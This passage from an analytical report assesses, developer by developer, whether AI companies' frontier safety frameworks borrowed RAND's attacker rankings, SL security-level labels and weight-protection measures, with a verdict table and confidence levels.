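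The White House and Seoul commitments require companies to protect weights, but they don't rank attackers or specify how much protection is enough for a particular model, so a company that wrote "SL3" in its framework needed another source for the number.

### A verdict for each developer

A shared feature is evidence of borrowing only if writers who had seen RAND's work would be more likely to include it than writers who hadn't. Nearly every security team encrypts its weights, so encryption is almost no evidence of borrowing. An unusual detail, such as Microsoft's pairing of "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", can be stronger evidence than a long list of common measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten writers who knew RAND's classes would use such a pairing, but only one in a hundred of the others. If the odds of borrowing were even before we saw the phrase, they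 would now be ten to one in favour, a probability of about 91 per cent.

The table gives a separate verdict, with a confidence level, for each of the three things a developer could take from RAND. For developers other than Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the verdicts are based mainly on the passages METR had quoted by December 2025.

| Developer | Ranking of attackers | SL labels | Security measures |
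|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Largely its own in 2023, later closer to RAND's (medium) | Borrowed (very high) | Borrowed in 2023 (very high) |
| Google DeepMind | Borrowed, after a scale of its own based on access (high) | Borrowed (very high) | Mostly its own (medium) |
| Magic | Unclear | Not used | Borrowed (high) |
| Microsoft | Probably borrowed, perhaps indirectly (medium) | Not used | Some from Google, one perhaps from RAND (low to medium) |
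| G42 | Its own (medium) | Its own, despite the similar name (medium) | Unclear |
| xAI | Its own or common usage (medium) | Not used | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere | No ranking found | Not used | Probably not from RAND (low) |
| Naver | No ranking found | Not used | None found |

A single verdict for each company would be misleading, as Anthropic's case shows. Anthropic could have ranked attackers without RAND, and perhaps did, but it acknowledged the source of its 2023 measures and wrote "RAND SL4" in its 2026 policy. It also relied on RAND's judgement when it explained that policy. According to an unofficial summary of the announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cited RAND for the view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible", though RAND had written this specifically about SL5.

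The label could have reached Anthropic's policy through another developer. Google thanks Jarrah Bloomfield for contributing to its May 2024 framework, which compares its levels with RAND's, and the SL5 Task Force's 2026 standard lists Bloomfield at Anthropic. But Bloomfield isn't known to have worked on Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic had known RAND's work since 2023, so it could have taken the label directly from RAND.

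Google DeepMind is the clearest mixed case. Its use of SLSA also suggests that it built its first, access-based scale separately. Google asked for SLSA's third level at its own level 1, which it equated with RAND's L3, whereas RAND's final report doesn't include that requirement until SL4. Google's levels ran from 0 to 4, like those of the industrial standard IEC 62443. This is probably a coincidence, because level 0 in IEC 62443 means no particular protection, while Google's level 0 already included standard industry controls.

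Google then replaced its scale with RAND's in February 2025. Its team had already written five levels without copying RAND's, so Google can't have switched for lack of an alternative. Independent development is a good explanation for the 2024 scale, but it doesn't explain the 2025 one.

By its own account, Magic took its measures from RAND, which it cites. Its distinction between non-state and "eventually" state-level attackers is too common to trace. Microsoft's pairing of criminals with insiders makes borrowing from RAND more likely, because neither of the older rankings pairs them. Confidence is only medium because Microsoft doesn't cite RAND in the quoted passages and could have found the pairing in another document. Microsoft also expects to need a hardware limit on outgoing data, but this is weaker evidence because engineers trying to stop someone from copying a very large file could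 easily think of it themselves.

G42 has four numbered security levels, as does IEC 62443 excluding SL 0, but its definitions match neither that standard nor RAND's scale. IEC 62443 doesn't cover state attackers until SL 4, whereas G42 includes them at level 2. xAI's single threshold, protection against a motivated non-state actor, is close to the one Anthropic published in 2023. xAI could have taken it from Anthropic or from the ordinary distinction between states and everyone else.

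OpenAI's security staff evidently know RAND's scale, since the company's security chief helped with the SL5 standard, but nothing in the quoted parts of OpenAI's framework depends on the scale. The White House commitments and ordinary security practice are enough to explain what OpenAI and Meta wrote about weights. The same is true of Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere, which describe mostly standard controls. Confidence is low for all five because a team that had read RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2 and described those measures in its own words would have written much the same text.
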